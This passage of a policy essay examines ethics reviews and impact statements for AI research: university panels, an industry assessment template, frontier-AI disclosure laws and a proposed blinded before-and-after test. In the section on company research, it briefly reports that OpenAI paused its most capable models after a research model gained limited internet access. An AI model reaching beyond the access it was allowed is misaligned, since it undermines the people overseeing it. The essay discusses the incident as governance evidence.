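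For small universities, staffing a review panel may be harder than having researchers write a one-page statement. David Magnus, a founder of Stanford's review, was worried about scale too. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, he said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. If two people spend an hour each on 4,000 proposals, that is 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Bernstein and colleagues thought that trained staff could clear about half the proposals before professors saw them, much like the screening step in environmental review. Several small universities could also share one panel.

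The objection that officials could use impact statements to steer research politically has the least satisfactory reply. The draft NSF rules that Cobb describes would send funding recommendations through senior leadership and let the agency end a grant because of "changes in priorities". An official who disliked research on bias in police software could use such rules to refuse it without any statement about harm. But a statement would give the official reasons for refusal in the applicants' own words, especially if the applicants were honest about possible harms.

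Bernstein and colleagues answered the related worry about academic freedom by saying that researchers can look for money elsewhere. That answer is fair for a small university grant, but much less so when the funder is the federal government. A better safeguard is to let the panel set conditions but not rank proposals, and to require it to publish its principles and its reasons for any refusal. HAI's 2026 call, however, lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria. In 2021, one engineer had feared something similar, a weighted score of scientific merit and benefit to society. The effect on the ranking may be small, because the panel sees only proposals that HAI already wants to fund.

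### Research inside companies

Funders and conferences can't require impact statements from a company that pays for its own research and doesn't publish it. The largest AI models come from such companies, and their research can reach millions of users within months.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) presents an impact assessment template for industry, based on interviews with company researchers. Four things influenced whether these researchers dealt with the harms their work might do: their relationship with the teams that turn research into products, a company culture that valued speed and innovation, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it. Deng and colleagues tested the template for a week with 15 interns at a large American technology company and found both strengths and limitations. A week is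 too short to see whether a project turns out differently, and interns have less power to change a project than almost anyone else in a company.

Companies have one advantage over universities because they control the whole path from experiment to product, so a manager who reads a worrying statement can stop the work at any point. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. It said it had also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. It also reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

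These reviews come at roughly the points the breeder reactor case suggests, when researchers have learned something and can still act on it. OpenAI also says it paused its most advanced work, which no conference could have made it do. But it says the pause followed an incident, so the pause is not evidence that a written review would have caught the problem beforehand. OpenAI decides what counts as safe enough, and it loses money when the answer is no. Outsiders know about the system mainly from the company's account.

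### Laws that reach companies

Several laws now require the largest developers to disclose risks, mostly when they release a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a general plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. For models they use only internally, they send summaries of their risk assessments to a state agency, normally every three months, and the public does not see them. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

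The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models may pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes such risks in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. Many developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to send the Commission a report on such a model's risks before putting it on the market, and to publish a summary where that would help reduce the risks. The Act does not generally cover research and testing on a system before it reaches the market.

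California's internal-use summaries come closest to a statement about research in progress, but they cover models that already exist. None of these laws requires a company to publish an account of possible harms before starting a project, as an agency must before building a road. The laws also leave out most of the harms in this field. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A small voice-cloning company would be far below the computing threshold, and a thousand separate frauds would not count as one incident.

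### A before-and-after test

If each proposal were archived before and after the review, people who don't know which version is which could compare them. This would provide evidence about the projects in place of the researchers' opinions.

Nishi and colleagues did something close to this for conference papers. In ICLR's public records, they found 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, and they traced 446 of these to a later version. They then compared the two versions of each paper, looking at the parts that had raised the ethical concern. In 217 cases nothing relevant had changed, and in another 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording. In the remaining 76 (17%), the authors had changed the methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details, adding a safety test or restricting access to data.

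The 17% could be too high or too low. The researchers had no comparison group of unflagged papers, so they may have counted improvements that authors would have made anyway. They also knew which version came first, which could have biased them toward seeing improvement. On the other hand, they could not count projects that authors had abandoned because of a flag.

A funder could avoid most of these problems. It would keep three versions of every project: the submitted proposal, the approved proposal, and a description of what the team finally did and released. An editor would put all three into the same format and remove dates, replies to the panel and general remarks about ethics, leaving only the data, methods and plans for release. Readers would get two versions of a project in random order and say which was less likely to do harm.

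If the review had no effect, they would pick the later version about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the funder needs

n = (1.960 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 194 pairs.

Stanford's panel sent back only 16 proposals in its first year, and the others had no reason to change after submission. At that rate, the panel would need twelve years to collect enough pairs of original and revised proposals, so several funders would have to pool their archives.

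Comparing the submitted and approved versions would show only whether applicants had promised something better, so the final version is needed to check whether they kept the promise. Because projects change for many other reasons over a year or two, the check on the final version also needs a second set of projects, matched by field and size, from a programme without an ethics review. Even then, the test would miss what the Stanford engineers did in their two hours before submitting. To measure that, a funder would have to tell some applicants, chosen at random and before they started writing, that they did not need a statement.

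Stanford could start with its own files, which include the proposals and the panel's comments from more than 160 projects. Many of the earliest projects have had time to publish their results.
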